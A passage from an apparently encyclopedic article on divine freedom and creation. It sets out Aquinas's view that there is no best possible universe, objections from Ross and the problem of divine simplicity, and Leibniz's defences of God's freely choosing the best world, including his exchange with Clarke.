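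Aquinas gives Lombard's answer to the premise that God can do only what is fitting and just. Abelard also relied on the claim that God attends to the value of each good. Aquinas's argument about ends addresses that claim by explaining why even perfect attention to goodness would not single out one universe. But if God's goodness is so far above every universe that any of them would serve it, does it give God any guidance in choosing between a splendid universe and a dull one?

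### Better things and better ways of making them

Aquinas thinks that some universes would be better than this one. In *Whether God can do better than what He does?* he begins with individual things. Part of a thing's goodness belongs to its essence, which makes it the kind of thing it is. Being rational, for example, belongs to the essence of a human being. God cannot give a thing a better essence, because the result would be a different thing, just as a number greater than four would not be four. But a thing can also have goodness beyond its essence, as when a human being is virtuous or wise, and God could have given the things he made more of this goodness. He could also have made other things better than any he made.

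The question whether God can "do better" is therefore ambiguous, and Aquinas uses grammar to distinguish three meanings. If "better" stands for a thing, God can do better, because for each thing he makes he can make something better. If "better" is an adverb describing how God acts, he cannot, because he could not act with greater wisdom or goodness than he does. If the adverb describes the condition of the thing made, he can, within the limits of the thing's essence.

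This bears on step 2 of the six-step argument, the premise that a perfectly good being necessarily does the best it can. Aquinas can agree that God always acts in the best way but deny that God always makes the best thing. On his view, the quality of the maker's act does not depend on the quality of the product. A great poet can put as much skill into a couplet as into an epic. Rowe later attacked this view by questioning whether a perfect being's act could be beyond improvement when its product is not.

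In the same article, Aquinas replies to Abelard's comparison between the making of creatures and the begetting of the Son, which one of the objections traces to Augustine. He answers that it belongs to the nature of a son to equal his father at maturity, but it does not belong to the nature of any creature to be better than God made it. A less excellent creature lacks nothing it ought to have, so God has not withheld anything from it out of envy.

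Aquinas argues that the universe as a whole could not be better, given the things that now exist, because God has arranged them in the most beautiful order, and the good of the universe consists in that order. If God improved one thing by itself, he would spoil the proportion, as overstretching one string of a harp spoils the melody. Yet God could make other things, or add to those he has made, "and then there would be another and a better universe."

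Some readers have found a contradiction here, since Aquinas says both that the universe could not be better and that there could be a better one. Liccione points out that the first claim holds the contents of the universe fixed and the second does not. Let T be any collection of things that God might make. The two claims then fit together as follows:

- For the things that exist, there is a best order, and God has given it to them.
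- For any T in its best order, there is another collection T′ which, in its own best order, makes a better universe.

Keltz extends the first claim to every collection. He groups possible worlds that contain the same amount and quality of things, and holds that each group has a best world, although no world is the best of all. On this reading, God's freedom lies almost entirely in choosing which things to make, because he then has to give them the order that suits them best.

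The harp example does not quite prove the first claim. Tightening one string puts it out of tune with the others, but raising them all in proportion preserves the melody at a higher pitch. Aquinas allows that God could make people wiser than they are, and if God improved everything else to match, the proportion might survive. So the example rules out improving one part alone, but it is less clear that it rules out improving all the parts together.

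### Why no universe is the best

Keltz explains why, for Aquinas, there could be a better universe than any given one. Whatever God makes depends on him, and what depends on another is less perfect than what does not, so no creature could equal God. God made many kinds of creature because no single kind could represent his goodness adequately. All of them together still fall short, and so would any larger or more varied collection. Keltz borrows Kretzmann's example of someone trying to represent a geometer's straight line with pencilled dots. The line is continuous, infinite and invisible, and the dots are none of these. More dots in the right places would improve the picture, but no picture made of dots could be the best possible one.

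Aquinas does hold that God could make nothing better than certain created things, namely the human nature of Christ, the happiness of the blessed and the Virgin Mary. Their connection with God gives them a kind of infinite dignity. But God could still add other good things to the universe that contains them, so it is not the best possible.

If there is no best universe, God cannot be required to make it. But as Skrzypek's argument showed, God might still have to create something, and Aquinas relies on the argument from ends and means to deny this.

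The endless series of better universes also leaves open how God settles on one. God cannot choose a universe because it is the best, since no universe is, and if God chose one because it was better than another, that reason would apply even more strongly to the next universe in the series.

Liccione thinks that Aquinas can do without a reason of this comparative kind. He imagines a man who wants to spend an evening doing something that befits a good husband. The man could take his wife to the cinema or stay at home and cook for her, but has no time for both. Whichever he does, he has a good reason for it, but that reason would have supported the other equally well. In the same way, God has a reason to create this universe, because it befits his goodness, but no reason to create it rather than another, or rather than nothing. Liccione concludes that the existence of the universe has a full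 explanation and is still mysterious.

This partly answers Budziszewski's dilemma, since a husband who chooses the cinema is neither a tyrant nor under compulsion. But the two evenings, like the craftsman's tools, are supposed to be equally good, whereas Aquinas's universes are not. If one evening were plainly better for the couple, people would expect a reason for choosing the worse one.

Aquinas could answer from his argument about disproportion. A better universe contains more good, but it does not serve God's end any better, because that end is God's own goodness, which is already complete and which no universe comes measurably closer to matching. The options are therefore equal as ways of serving that end. This answer is consistent, but it depends on the view that God chooses creatures only for the sake of his own goodness. Someone who thinks a perfectly good being would also care about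 how much good its creatures enjoy will not accept that the options are equal.

### Ross's charge that only one world is possible

The American philosopher James Ross argued in 1962 that Aquinas cannot keep both God's perfection and God's freedom. Keltz reports the argument, which starts from the statement that God communicates his goodness as much as possible:

1. God's will is such that it communicates his goodness to other things as far as possible.
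2. So God could will only the world that does this to the highest degree, which is the best possible world.
3. If God could not will a thing to exist, it is absolutely impossible.
4. So no world other than the actual one is possible.

This is modal collapse, and Ross accordingly groups Aquinas with Leibniz and with Spinoza, who held that everything follows necessarily from God's nature.

Keltz attacks the second step. If no world communicates God's goodness to the highest degree, the first step cannot commit God to making one. Keltz is clearly right about what Aquinas says, since Aquinas states that God could make a better universe.

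It still leaves a difficulty about the first step. If God had to communicate his goodness *as far as possible*, and every universe could be surpassed, God would fail no matter what he made. So the phrase must mean something weaker. Keltz proposes that God aims to communicate his goodness to a degree he determines, through a hierarchy of creatures, some of whom can know him. Any universe perfectly ordered to this purpose achieves it completely, and a universe with more in it would not achieve it any better.

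The proposal fits poorly with the pencilled dots, where each added dot improves the picture of the line. It also shifts the question to how God decides how fully to communicate his goodness. But it does save Aquinas from the contradiction Ross alleged.

The third step is also doubtful. For Aquinas, something is absolutely possible if its terms are compatible. "Socrates is sitting" is possible because nothing in Socrates excludes sitting, while "a man is a donkey" is impossible because being a man excludes being a donkey. On this account, what is possible does not depend on what God is disposed to will. A defender of Ross could reply that a possible world includes God as well as creatures, so a world in which God wills something he could not will is itself contradictory. Leibniz faced the same reply.

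Ross later took a different view of how possibility depends on God. In *Aquinas' exemplarism; Aquinas' Voluntarism* he rejects the common reading on which Aquinas's God has an idea, like a photograph or a blueprint, of every possible thing. He argues that this reading is inconsistent with Aquinas's principles, because no collection of individuals could exhaust the ways in which a nature might exist. If he is right, it is misleading to picture God choosing from a complete catalogue of worlds, and a mistake to look for the best world in it.

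### If God is his own act of will

Aquinas's doctrine of divine simplicity causes more serious trouble. According to this doctrine, God has no parts of any kind. God's power, wisdom and goodness are not several things in God, and none of them is distinct from God. God also has no accidental features, meaning features within himself that he could have lacked. A man may be cheerful today and gloomy tomorrow, but nothing in God is like that. The same goes for God's willing, which is not something that God does in addition to being God. The difficulty is then easy to state:

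1. God is identical with his act of will.
2. God exists necessarily and could not be different.
3. So God's act of will exists necessarily and could not be different.
4. God's act of will is the willing of this universe.
5. So God could not have willed another universe, or none.

Aquinas raises a version of this himself as the third objection in *Whether whatever God wills He wills necessarily?* He replies that when God wills something he does not will necessarily, his willing it is neither natural to him nor contrary to his nature, but voluntary. "Voluntary" is the right word for what Aquinas wants to defend, but the reply does not explain how something voluntary in this sense can be identical with a nature that could not have been otherwise.

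In his reply to the next objection, he adds that a necessary cause can have a non-necessary connection with its effect because of some lack in the effect. Here the lack is that God's perfect goodness can do without the effect. Aquinas therefore locates the contingency in creatures, not in God.

Stump and Kretzmann build their answer on these hints, starting with easier cases. In the Bible, God talks to Cain, talks to Abraham and sends hail on Egypt. If each of these actions were identical with God, they would be identical with each other, which is absurd. Stump and Kretzmann reply that God performs a single timeless act that has many effects at different times. Likewise, a man may turn on the light, wake the dog and frighten a prowler by flipping one switch.

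They regard free choice as the hardest problem, and take the decision to create as the test case. Their solution has three parts:

- God's choice to create is free and also necessary on a supposition.
- The difference between what God wills absolutely and what he wills only on a supposition is not a real division in God.
- That God's willing is necessary on a supposition does not make what he wills necessary.

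They support the second part with the example of Monica, who looks into a mirror and sees, in a single glance, herself and whatever else is in view. She could not look straight into the mirror without seeing herself, but the other things might have been different. One can therefore distinguish what she had to see from what she happened to see, but this doesn't mean her glance has two parts, because the distinction comes from the objects and how they are related to the glance. Similarly, in one act God wills both himself, whom he must will, and creatures, which he need not have willed.

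For the third part they rely on the *Summa contra Gentiles*, where Aquinas argues that God wills not only that certain things exist but also how they exist. If God wills that some things be contingent, they will be contingent. Stump and Kretzmann suggest human free will as an example.

They revise the doctrine in the first part. God is timeless, so he never goes from being undecided to having decided. But in some possible worlds he does not create, so they accept that he is not the same in every possible world. To reconcile this with simplicity, they group together all the possible histories that branch from one starting point. Within each group, God is completely fixed and has no accidental features, but he may have willed something else in a group with a different starting point. They propose that Aquinas meant only that God is fixed in this way within each group, and they concede that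 this in a sense weakens the doctrine.

The concession matters because it raises a problem whether or not God would have been different within himself had there been no universe. If he would have been exactly the same, the example of Monica works, because "the willing of this universe" describes God's act by its relation to something outside him, and the argument fails between steps 4 and 5. But it is then hard to say how God's will explains the existence of a universe, since nothing in him differs between creating and not creating. If God's act would itself have been different, his will can explain the difference, but then something in God could have been otherwise, which the original doctrine ruled out. Stump and Kretzmann's talk of a God who differs between worlds points to the second option, while the example of the glance fits the first better.

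They also need the alternatives to be equally good. In their account of Aquinas, a human will can refrain from pursuing a good, and can shift the mind's attention from one thing to another. God can do neither, because he is never idle and never overlooks anything, so he can only choose between equally good alternatives. They compare him to a doctor who can cure a child's throat infection with either of two antibiotics, and treat God's willing only himself as one of two equally good ways for him to will goodness. In a note they admit that other elements of Aquinas's theology suggest Aquinas is not entitled to this claim.

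### Scotus and the single instant

Stump and Kretzmann say that Socrates, who is running now, could have been not running, because at an earlier time he could have brought that about. God has no earlier time, so they avoid saying that God *could have* willed not to create, and say only that it *might have been the case* that God willed not to create. This is a thin kind of freedom if it means that God never has the power to do otherwise.

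Duns Scotus (c. 1266 to 1308), a Franciscan who taught a generation after Aquinas, argued that a free choice does not require an earlier time when the options were still open. He imagines a will that exists for only one instant and wills something in that instant, so it could not have left its options open beforehand and cannot change its mind afterwards. Scotus argues that if this will acts freely, it has the power at that same instant to will the opposite instead, though not to will both together.

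Stump and Kretzmann doubt that anything in time could exist for only an instant, but Scotus needs the example only to separate the power from the passage of time, which matters most for a God who is outside time. Scotus can say without qualification that God, in willing to create, has the power not to. He agrees with Aquinas that God loves himself necessarily, so this power concerns only creatures. Scotus says there is no cause for God's will choosing these creatures and not others, except that the will is the will. Al-Ghazali had similarly said that choosing between equals is what a will does.

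## Leibniz: certain to choose the best, yet not forced

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646 to 1716), a German philosopher and mathematician, would not have accepted Scotus's answer that God's will chose these creatures because the will is the will. He relied on the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything that is so has a reason why it is so and not otherwise. On his view, God made this world because it is the best one possible. But Leibniz also wanted God to have made it freely. He wanted to avoid both Descartes's God, who he thought chooses arbitrarily, and Spinoza's, who he thought does not choose at all.

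### Descartes and Spinoza on God's will

René Descartes (1596 to 1650) taught that God freely made even the truths of mathematics. Pierre Bayle, a French critic whose objections Leibniz answers throughout his *Theodicy* (1710), took this to mean that God could have made three times three equal ten. On this view, God has no prior reasons for willing anything, because nothing is true or good until God wills it.

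In the *Theodicy* (available in English from Project Gutenberg), Leibniz objects that people would then have no reason to praise God, since he would have done equally well by doing the opposite. Nobody could trust God either, because the rule that one must keep reasonable promises would be a decree he could repeal. Leibniz adds that Descartes keeps only the name of freedom, because a necessary truth has no alternatives to choose between. He also suspects that Descartes did not seriously believe the doctrine.

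Leibniz agrees that eternal truths depend on God, but on God's understanding rather than his will. Bayle worried that this would subject God to a kind of fate. Leibniz replies that this supposed fate is only God's own nature, which supplies the rules for his wisdom and goodness.

Baruch Spinoza (1632 to 1677) denied that God has any choice. In Part I of his *Ethics*, he holds that everything follows from God's nature in the same way that it follows from a triangle's nature that its angles add up to two right angles (proposition 17). He also holds that God could not have produced things in any other way or order (proposition 33). Robert Adams (1977), in *Leibniz's Theories of Contingency*, explains that this leaves little for a will to do. For Spinoza, God does not act for an end, and things are good or bad only in how they affect us. Everything possible becomes actual, so God has nothing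 to exclude by choosing.

Leibniz compares this God to a semicircle. Lines drawn from the two ends of its diameter to any point on the arc meet at a right angle, but the semicircle neither knows this nor wills it. He calls such necessity blind. He disputes the claim that everything possible is actual by pointing to the romances of Madeleine de Scudéry, which contain no contradiction, although nobody believes their events have all happened somewhere. A follower of Spinoza could answer that the stories seem possible only because readers do not know the causes that rule them out.

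Leibniz had once been close to Spinoza's conclusion. In a May 1671 letter to the jurist Magnus Wedderkopf, which Adams analyses, he traced Pontius Pilate's damnation to a lack of faith, the lack of faith to inattention, and the inattention to Pilate's not seeing the use of paying attention. Leibniz argued that such a series has to end in God's understanding of what is best, and that God cannot fail to will the best. He concluded that everything that happens is necessary, but thought this did no harm to freedom because it left the will and the use of reason in place. He later noted on his copy that he had corrected this view, since sins can be certain to happen without happening necessarily. In much of his later writing on freedom, he tried to explain the difference between certainty and necessity.

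### Why there has to be a best world

Aquinas could let God choose among universes none of which is best. Leibniz could not, and in the *Theodicy* he argues that a best world must exist:

1. God does nothing without a sufficient reason.
2. If every possible world had a better one above it, God would have no sufficient reason to make any of them.
3. So God would have made no world.
4. But God has made a world, so one possible world is the best.

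He compares the situation in step 2 to a decree to make a ball when there is no reason to choose any particular size. Such a decree could never take effect. A decree to draw a line from a point to a given straight line could take effect, even if it mentions no angle, because the perpendicular stands out from the other lines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, the best world is the one that best combines simple laws with a rich variety of things.

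Leibniz needs there to be exactly one best world, because God would have no sufficient reason to choose between two worlds tied for best, or to choose any world from an endless series of better ones. The argument also depends on what counts as a sufficient reason. The husband in Liccione's example has a good reason to choose either evening, but no reason to prefer one to the other. If such a reason is sufficient, God could create a world even though a better one was possible.

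### Moral necessity and its sources

Leibniz holds that since God never acts against reason, he is certain to choose the best world. Leibniz calls this certainty moral necessity and denies that it takes away God's freedom. In *Making the Case for God*, a short Latin companion to the *Theodicy*, he explains that the opposite of what is metaphysically necessary implies a contradiction, while the opposite of what is morally necessary is merely unfitting.

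He illustrates this with someone who wants to go from one place to another. The straight line is the single best route, and there are countless others. Nothing forces the traveller to go straight, but a traveller who chooses the best route will take the straight line.

The term "moral necessity" had two meanings before Leibniz applied it to God. In the jurisprudence of his time, in which he had trained, it meant obligation, or what people must do to remain good. Walschots (2024), in *Moral Necessity, Possibility, and Impossibility from Leibniz to Kant*, traces the other meaning to Spanish Jesuit theologians of the early seventeenth century, who used the term to explain how an act of will can be free yet in some sense necessary. Adams, in the later essay *Moral Necessity*, names Diego Ruiz de Montoya (1562–1632) and Diego Granado (1571–1632) as the first of them. They held that when people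 freely choose something they see as good, their inclinations and their view of what is valuable make the choice morally necessary, though not logically or naturally necessary.

Leibniz said that he knew some of these authors but did not know their works closely. According to Gaston Grua, a scholar of Leibniz's manuscripts whom Adams cites, Leibniz did not begin to call God's actions morally necessary until 1707.

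If moral necessity is obligation, calling God's choice of the best morally necessary means that he would not be perfectly good if he chose anything else. This does not explain why he chooses as he does. Adams originally read Leibniz this way, as Samuel Clarke had, but the philosopher Michael Murray persuaded him that the *Theodicy* also uses the phrase to explain choices. In this second sense, it means that God chooses the best world because it is the best.

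Moral necessity differs from blind necessity because it depends on what is good. The angle in a semicircle would be a right angle whether or not that was good, but God's choice depends on God's understanding of how good each world is. If a different world had been best, God would have chosen that one.

In some passages Leibniz applies moral necessity to every voluntary choice, including sins, and not just to the choices of the wise. In 1711 his Jesuit friend Bartholomew Des Bosses got him to agree that it would be better to use the term only for doing good. Adams doubts that Leibniz meant the concession, because in the last months of his life Leibniz again used the term for the way every mind follows its strongest inclination. If Adams is right, moral necessity describes how minds in general choose, and God is special because his strongest inclination is always towards what is really best.

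### Three conditions of freedom

Bayle protested that Leibniz's God suffers three kinds of servitude, because his wisdom compels him to create, to create exactly this work, and to create it in exactly these ways. In the *Theodicy* Leibniz answers that people are slaves to outside force or to their own passions, and God is subject to neither. He adds that nobody is less of a slave than someone who acts by their own choice and for the best reasons. He thinks pitying God for being unable to do worse would be as odd as pitying him for being unable to destroy himself.

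This answer relies on two of Leibniz's conditions for freedom, intelligence and spontaneity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free act must be intelligent, so that the agent clearly understands the options, and spontaneous, so that it comes from within the agent. It must also be contingent, which for Leibniz means that it is not metaphysically necessary. Intelligence is close to responsiveness to reasons and spontaneity is close to being the source of the act, and Leibniz's God has both to the highest degree.

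Contingency is harder to secure. Leibniz did not require it in 1671, and Adams thinks Leibniz later insisted on it because he wanted God's choice to make a real difference to what exists. Leibniz defended it in several ways, some stronger than others.

### Worlds that are possible in themselves

Leibniz's most frequent defence is that the worlds God rejects remain possible. In a paper from about 1681, which Adams translates, he accepts that God by nature wills the best and cannot will anything else to exist, but he denies that everything else is therefore impossible. He counts something as possible in its own nature if it contains no contradiction, even if adding that God exists and is good produces one.

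Bayle had asked what contradiction there would have been in Spinoza's dying at Leiden instead of The Hague, where he did die. Leibniz replies that there would have been none, so God had the power to bring about either event. God's wisdom still favoured The Hague, because Spinoza's death there belonged to the best series of events as a whole. Leibniz likewise thinks that Abelard, who granted that a damned man can be saved, should have said, like everyone else, that God can save him. In this sense Leibniz can also grant, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil* quotes, that God could have made a world without evil or no world at all.

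On Leibniz's behalf, Adams answers the objection that a world too poor for God to choose is impossible in itself because its inferiority is part of its nature. He distinguishes two descriptions of a world. Its *basic concept* covers everything that happens in it, including what its inhabitants think and do. Its *complete concept* adds how it compares with other worlds and whether God chooses it. A world is possible in itself if its basic concept is free of contradiction, even if its complete concept includes God's rejection of it.

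A more serious objection is that whatever follows from something necessary is itself necessary. Leibniz raised it himself in his 1673 dialogue *The Philosopher's Confession*. God's existence is necessary, and the sins in this series of events follow from it, so the sins are necessary. His first reply was that a statement about *some* things can follow from statements about *all* things, so perhaps something contingent can follow from something necessary. But the comparison does not help, because a contingent truth could have been false while the necessary truth was still true, and then the one would not follow from the other.

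Leibniz then revised the reply to say that what follows from something necessary *through itself* need not be necessary *through itself*. That is true, but it changes the meaning of "necessary". On this meaning, the sins are hypothetically necessary, like Socrates's sitting. But Socrates could have been standing, whereas the hypothesis here, that a perfect God exists, could not have been false. So the sins are still unavoidable, even though something outside them makes them necessary.

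Leibniz's reply to Thomas Hobbes has the same weakness. Hobbes argued that what never happens is impossible, because some condition it required was missing. Leibniz answers in the *Theodicy* that the missing condition could have existed too. This answer works for most conditions, but the series eventually reaches God's choice of a different world, and by Leibniz's own account God cannot make that choice.

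Leibniz usually uses "world" to mean the whole collection of finite things, which leaves God out. A possible world in the sense used so far also includes God and what God chooses. If God could not choose an inferior collection of creatures, then no possible world in this broader sense contains it, even if that collection is internally coherent. The result is modal collapse.

The defence therefore concerns God's options, not God's power to choose them. Suppose a loving parent could not bring herself to hurt her child. A story in which she hurts the child contains no contradiction, but that does not show that she could have done it. Adams accepts most of this criticism but thinks it leaves out what Leibniz wanted from contingency. If other worlds are coherent, God's judgement of their value keeps them from existing, rather than their own natures, so God's choice is essential to explaining why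 this world exists. This is a real difference from Spinoza, and it supports God's responsiveness to reasons, but it does not give God alternative possibilities.

### Proofs that never end

Leibniz's second defence comes from his theory of truth. He held that in every true statement the concept of the subject contains the concept of the predicate, as the concept of a bachelor contains being unmarried. This seems to make every truth necessary, since denying one would be like saying that some bachelor is married. Leibniz drew on mathematics to answer that the concept may contain the predicate even when no finite proof can show that it does.

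Compare the statement that 2 + 2 = 4. Given that 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1 and 4 is 3 + 1, the proof takes a few substitutions:

- 2 + 2 = 2 + 1 + 1
- 2 + 1 + 1 = 3 + 1
- 3 + 1 = 4

An equation is proved by replacing the terms on each side with their definitions until both sides are the same. Leibniz calls a truth necessary if someone could prove it in a finite number of such steps.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a truth of arithmetic with the statement that Judas betrayed Christ. Explaining why the statement about Judas is true requires explaining why a Judas with that history existed. He existed because he belongs to the best possible world, and explaining why that world is best would require comparing it with infinitely many others. Every reason has a further reason, and the analysis never reaches an identity such as 4 = 4. In Leibniz's essay on contingency, which Early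 Modern Texts publishes in translation, only God grasps the whole series, in a single act of the mind.

Bertrand Russell concluded that such truths would seem contingent only to people who cannot complete the analysis. Adams replies that Russell treats a point about logic as one about ignorance. Even God does not see the end of the analysis, because it has no end. God knows these truths without proving them, so by Leibniz's definition they are contingent for God as well.

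The defence has other difficulties:

- **Infinite series can have finite proofs.** Lison (2019), in *What Does God Know but can't Say?*, points out that Leibniz's own calculus shows in finitely many steps how to add up infinitely many parts. A short proof establishes, for example, that ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 1. So the presence of infinitely many parts does not show that an analysis can never end.
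- **The proof might be lucky.** If the complete concept of Judas contains everything true of him, "betrayer of Christ" could be the first item that the analysis reaches. It would then end after one step. Adams notes that Leibniz needs a rule against this and does not seem to supply one.
- **The first two defences can disagree.** Leibniz says that nobody needs to examine the whole harmony of things to know that God will not damn an innocent person for ever. So there is a finite proof that this will not happen, which makes it necessary by the second defence. Yet Leibniz also says that such a damnation is possible in itself, which makes its absence contingent by the first.

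Even if these difficulties can be solved, the theory would give God less freedom than it seems to. In his later essay, Adams supposes for the sake of argument that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, but that no proof of this exists. An exception would still be impossible. Likewise, if God's choosing another world conflicts with what God is, the lack of a finite proof of the conflict does not make that choice possible.

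Leibniz's definition of contingency separates two properties that usually go together: being impossible to deny without contradiction and being true in every possible world. He counts only contradictions that a finite analysis can reach, so a truth can be contingent by his definition and still be true in every possible world.

### Could another world have been the best?

For Leibniz, this world exists because God chooses the best and this world is the best. His third defence draws on his second to explain which of those two facts is contingent. In several papers written between 1689 and 1706, he leaned towards saying that this world is only contingently the best. He could then accept that God necessarily chooses the best but deny that God necessarily chooses this world.

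The reasoning depends on where one puts the word "necessarily". Suppose that the judges of a competition must give the prize to the best essay and cannot break this rule. Necessarily, the best essay wins. Even if Maria's essay is the best, it does not follow that hers necessarily wins, because she could have written a worse one.

The example also shows a difficulty with the defence, because Maria's essay could have been worse, but it is hard to see how a possible world could have been. A possible world is everything that happens in it, and Leibniz says that if the smallest evil were missing from this world, it would no longer be this world. A world's ranking does not depend on God's decision either, since Leibniz insists, against Descartes, that the value of things does not come from God's will. Edwin Curley, whom Adams quotes, therefore presumes that this world is necessarily the best.

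Adams thinks Leibniz did believe it is contingent that this world is the best, but only in the sense that no finite proof can establish it, because each world has infinitely many aspects and there are infinitely many worlds to compare. This needs more argument, since having infinitely many competitors does not always make a comparison endless. One can prove that 1 is the smallest positive whole number without checking it against every other number. Leibniz would have to show that no similarly short proof is possible for worlds, and his remark about the damnation of the innocent suggests that finite reasoning can at least rule some worlds out.

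### Rowe's derivation

Rowe's earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the case against Leibniz as an argument about what follows from God's nature. With a final stage that brings in this particular world, it runs:

1. Necessarily, if God exists and is all-powerful, perfectly wise and perfectly good, then God chooses to create the best possible world.
2. Necessarily, God exists and is all-powerful, perfectly wise and perfectly good.
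3. So, necessarily, God chooses to create the best possible world.
4. Necessarily, this world is the best possible world.
5. So, necessarily, God chooses to create this world.

Leibniz cannot easily reject step 1. Rowe points to a passage of the *Theodicy* where Leibniz says that anyone who does less good than they could lacks wisdom or goodness. If so, a perfectly wise and good being who chose less than the best would be a contradiction. In a summary he added to the work, Leibniz also considers the objection that whoever does not choose the best lacks power, knowledge or goodness, and that God did not choose the best. He rejects only the second claim.

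Leibniz also accepts step 2, because he thinks one can prove God's existence from the idea of a perfect being. Steps 1 and 2 together give step 3. Rowe concludes that moral necessity cannot save God's freedom. If a choice is morally necessary, choosing otherwise would show some imperfection in God, and God cannot have any.

Leibniz often says that reasons "incline without necessitating". Rowe takes this to mean only that the act is not necessary in itself, even though it necessarily follows from the reasons. A human act can still be contingent in this sense, because the person might have had different reasons. But God's reasons come from perfect knowledge of the possible worlds and perfect love of the good, and God could not have lacked either.

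None of the three defences clearly defeats the argument. The claim that other worlds are possible in themselves is about what those worlds contain, so it does not conflict with any of the five steps. The claim that it is contingent which world is best contradicts step 4 and so blocks step 5, but it is compatible with step 3, so God would still be unable to choose less than the best. If necessity means finite provability, step 4 becomes doubtful, but the argument can be restated with "in every possible world" in place of "necessarily". Leibniz would then have to show that some other world is the best in at least one possible world, and the theory of infinite analysis does not show this.

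In the *Theodicy*, Leibniz denies that God necessarily wills the work most worthy of his wisdom, and he supports the denial by distinguishing moral from metaphysical necessity. Many readers have nevertheless taken him to believe that everything is necessary, though not blindly so. *The 'Necessity' of Leibniz's Rejection of Necessitarianism* argues that he rejected the belief that everything is necessary, whether blindly or not. This may well be right about Leibniz's intentions, but Rowe's argument is about what Leibniz's premises imply.

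### Adams and Murray on moral necessity

Perhaps moral necessity is a weaker connection than Rowe allows, so that God's nature makes the choice certain without making it necessary. Murray reads Leibniz roughly this way, though he is mainly concerned with human freedom. In his critical comments, Alfred Freddoso describes Murray as holding that Leibniz recognised a kind of necessity weaker than physical necessity. On this view, a person's dispositions are connected with a free choice so reliably that God can know the choice in advance, though they do not cause it in the ordinary way. Robert Sleigh, another Leibniz scholar, thinks Leibniz was simply a compatibilist who held that causes can make a free act physically necessary.

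Freddoso finds Murray's proposal more interesting than Sleigh's but less faithful to the texts. One of the main passages Murray cites describes the necessity that leads the wise to do good. Freddoso compares the wise to the blessed in heaven, whose goodness has become so firm that they can no longer choose evil. He argues that this is a happy kind of natural necessity, not a third kind alongside the physical and the metaphysical. Murray's reading also requires this necessity to govern every free act, which the passage does not say.

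Adams accepts the part of Murray's reading on which moral necessity explains choices, and he thinks it does so by value alone. When God chooses a world because it is the best, no further mechanism makes God respond to its being the best. Leibniz's explanations of choice end with the fact that something seemed best to the chooser, just as explanations in physics end with the most general laws of nature.

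But Adams doubts that Leibniz could contrast moral necessity with physical necessity in the way Murray suggests. In Leibniz's time "physical" described whatever flows from a thing's nature, as well as what is bodily. A mind can respond to value only because its nature enables it to recognise and pursue value. So if minds always choose what seems best to them, their natures help to determine the choice, and the choice is physically necessary in that older sense.

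Adams then tries to develop a less deterministic version of Leibniz. On this version, a different choice would involve no contradiction, not even an unprovable one. Something must still make the actual choice certain, and the natural candidate is the principle of sufficient reason, since there is a sufficient reason for the best option and none for any other. Leibniz gives this idea some support in *Freedom and Possibility*, where he says that necessary truths rest on the principle of contradiction, while contingent truths rest on the principle that whatever is more perfect or has more reason is true.

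The principle of sufficient reason guarantees that God will choose the best only if it could not fail, and in that case it rules out any other choice almost as firmly as a contradiction would. Leibniz's theory of truth also makes it hard to attribute to him a principle that could fail, because in that theory every truth depends on what concepts contain. Adams concludes that moral necessity gives an attractive account of how values explain choices but does little to soften Leibniz's determinism.

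Granado's version gives God more freedom than Leibniz's. In a passage that Adams quotes, Granado says that God's willing the best is morally but not physically necessary. He seems to allow that God's choice does not follow necessarily from God's nature, since nobody had suggested that bodily force compels God. This would stop Rowe's argument at step 1. Leibniz, however, wrote in the early 1680s that God wills the best by his own nature, and in 1698 that God's preference for the most perfect follows from that nature. Anyone who applies Murray's reading to God therefore has to explain how a choice can follow from God's nature without fail but not necessarily.

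## Leibniz against Clarke, 1715 to 1716

Samuel Clarke (1675 to 1729), an English clergyman and philosopher, argued that God's choice of the best can be certain without being necessary. He held that agents cause their choices and reasons never do, so God can always choose the best without being made to.

Clarke defended this view against Leibniz in an exchange of papers that began in November 1715. Leibniz had written to Caroline, Princess of Wales, to warn her about the theology of Isaac Newton and his followers. Clarke, Newton's neighbour and parish priest, replied on Newton's behalf. Each man wrote five papers, and Caroline passed them on. Clarke dated his last one 29 October 1716, and Leibniz died on 14 November without answering it.

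Caroline told Leibniz that Newton had advised on the replies. But Roger Ariew, who edited Leibniz and Clarke's *Correspondence* (2000), quotes the scholar Ezio Vailati's finding that there are no drafts by Newton, and that Clarke had already put forward all the philosophical positions in lectures, sermons and earlier letters. The account of God's will in these papers therefore seems to be Clarke's own.

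### Three equal particles

In his second paper, Leibniz illustrated the principle of sufficient reason with an example from Archimedes. If a balance is alike on both sides and carries equal weights, it stays at rest, because there is no reason for one side to go down rather than the other.

Clarke agreed that everything has a sufficient reason, but said the reason is often only "the mere will of God". In his example, God makes two pieces of matter that are exactly alike and puts one here and the other there. The reverse would have been just as good, so only God's will explains the arrangement. Clarke thought that a God who could not make such a choice would be no freer than a balance moved by weights. In his modernised text of *Exchange of papers between Leibniz and Clarke* (2007), Jonathan Bennett marks this example as the start of their most famous topic.

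Leibniz replied that Clarke accepted the principle only in words. If God can will something without any reason for willing it, then some things have no sufficient reason. He also turned the example into an argument against Newton's view that space exists independently of the bodies in it:

1. If space exists independently of bodies, every part of it is exactly like every other part.
2. God could then have swapped east and west for the whole universe, while keeping all bodies in the same positions relative to each other.
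3. God would have had no reason to prefer either arrangement.
4. God does nothing without a reason.
5. So space is only the order in which bodies exist together, and the two supposed arrangements are one and the same.

Leibniz said the same about time. Al-Ghazali had argued that God's will could pick one starting time for the world out of many that were alike. Leibniz answered that without a world there are no times to pick from, so it makes no sense to ask why God did not create everything a year sooner.

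This argument removes the choice instead of explaining how God makes it, and Clarke found a choice that it does not remove. If three equal particles lie in a row in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, God could have put them in the order *c*, *b*, *a* instead, even if space is only the order of bodies. He would have had no reason to prefer either order.

In his fourth paper Leibniz accepted that a God who does nothing without wisdom would never put three such particles in any order, and so would never make them. He concluded that no two real things are exactly alike, a principle he called the identity of indiscernibles. He recalled a gentleman who thought he could find two identical leaves in the garden of Herrenhausen, a palace of the rulers of Hanover. Princess Sophia challenged him to do it, and he searched for a long time without success.

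Leibniz had held the same view for years. In a 1707 letter to Pierre Coste, reproduced with the extracts in *From Leibniz's third letter to Clarke*, he wrote that if neither of two options were better, God would choose neither. He thought such a tie could never occur, because the universe, unlike an ellipse, has no line through its centre that divides it into matching halves.

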